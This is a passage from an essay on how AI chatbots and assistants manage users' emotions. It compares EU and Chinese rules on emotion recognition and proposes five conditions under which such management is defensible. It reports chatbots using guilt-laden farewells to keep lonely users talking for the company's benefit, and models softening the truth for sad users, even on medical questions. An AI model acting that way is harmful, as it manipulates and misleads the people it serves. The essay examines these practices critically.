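The emotional appeals that Díaz and Blatter describe help explain why the farewells work. A sad expression is an appeal for support, and people who are used to supporting each other may also support a chatbot. Díaz and Blatter add that an intention to manipulate can be a reason not to respond. A lonely user who stays another ten minutes because the chatbot seems hurt has taken responsibility for comforting it.

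### Two approaches in law

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover inferences from the content of written text.

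The developer's employer therefore may not use her webcam to judge whether she is angry at work, but the Act's ban doesn't stop a coding tool from searching her messages for swear words. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions from their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. Lawmakers were worried about the power employers and schools have over people, and about how unreliable emotion recognition is. The concern about unreliability applies equally to text and to customers.

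The first draft of China's rules for human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or signs of addiction. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave.

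The Chinese draft directly addresses the farewells that De Freitas studied, whereas the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques probably wouldn't cover ten extra minutes with a chatbot, because it applies only when the techniques cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But to protect users as the draft requires, companies must monitor how they feel, which gives companies a reason to collect information that an unscrupulous one could use to keep people talking. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools avoids this danger there, but it also prevents some help that a distressed employee or pupil might have welcomed. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring services to respond when users say they are in danger and forbidding them to use what they learn for any other purpose.

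### When management is defensible

The cases suggest five conditions, each of which faces a serious objection.

Managing a person's emotion is easiest to justify when the emotion keeps them from something they need, as when panic stops someone from following an instruction. But the manager decides when this is the case, and people who don't want to hear a complaint often tell the person making it to calm down first. An assistant can guard against this by doing whatever it can about the problem before it tries to change the person's mood. If the developer's message is clear enough to act on, the assistant doesn't need to calm her first.

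The assistant should also deal with whatever the emotion is about, whether or not the person has calmed down. An angry customer may be making an accusation that deserves an answer, and may forget to ask for one once soothed. When nobody can put the matter right, as with the widow's grief, the assistant can meet this condition by listening to her talk about her loss. For complaints, a company can test whether it meets the condition by comparing how often it fixes the same fault for customers who leave calm and customers who leave angry.

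A third condition is that the assistant says nothing false or misleading. Many people would lie to a dying man who asks whether his estranged son has forgiven him, and would think it cruel not to. That may be right for a friend, who knows him and will be accountable for the lie. An assistant answers millions of people and can't tell which of them would want to be deceived. Once users learn that it lies to sad people, its comfort will mean less to all of them. Judging by the warmth experiments, a model that learns to soften the truth for sad users may also do so when they ask about medicine.

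The person should also be able to accept the management if they know about it. A breathing exercise still works when the assistant explains its purpose, but a guilt-laden farewell would lose much of its force if the chatbot added that its maker wanted to lengthen the session. Some people know about the management and object to it. Fortune (2026) reports that users attached to GPT-4o disliked the newer GPT-5.2 partly because its guardrails look for possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o. These users are adults, and most were probably in no danger.

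Their objection has more force against discouraging a relationship than against checking on someone who may be suicidal, because an unnecessary check briefly irritates the user while a missed one may lead to a death. When it comes to relationships, a company can tell users what its guardrails do and let adults turn off the reminders about real friends, while keeping the protections for emergencies. Some isolated people might then be left with a chatbot that never suggests calling anyone, and users who have become dependent may be the first to turn the reminders off.

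Finally, management shouldn't serve the company at the user's expense, whether the user loses a refund, an evening or a true answer. It doesn't have to serve only the user. SoftBank's software, for example, is for the staff and harms few callers. Companies gain from almost any calm customer, so a benefit to the company doesn't show that the user was harmed. Users often can't see what they have lost, and the company, which can, has little reason to look. An outside auditor could check a sample of the conversations that ended happily, starting with those in which the customer had first complained about money.
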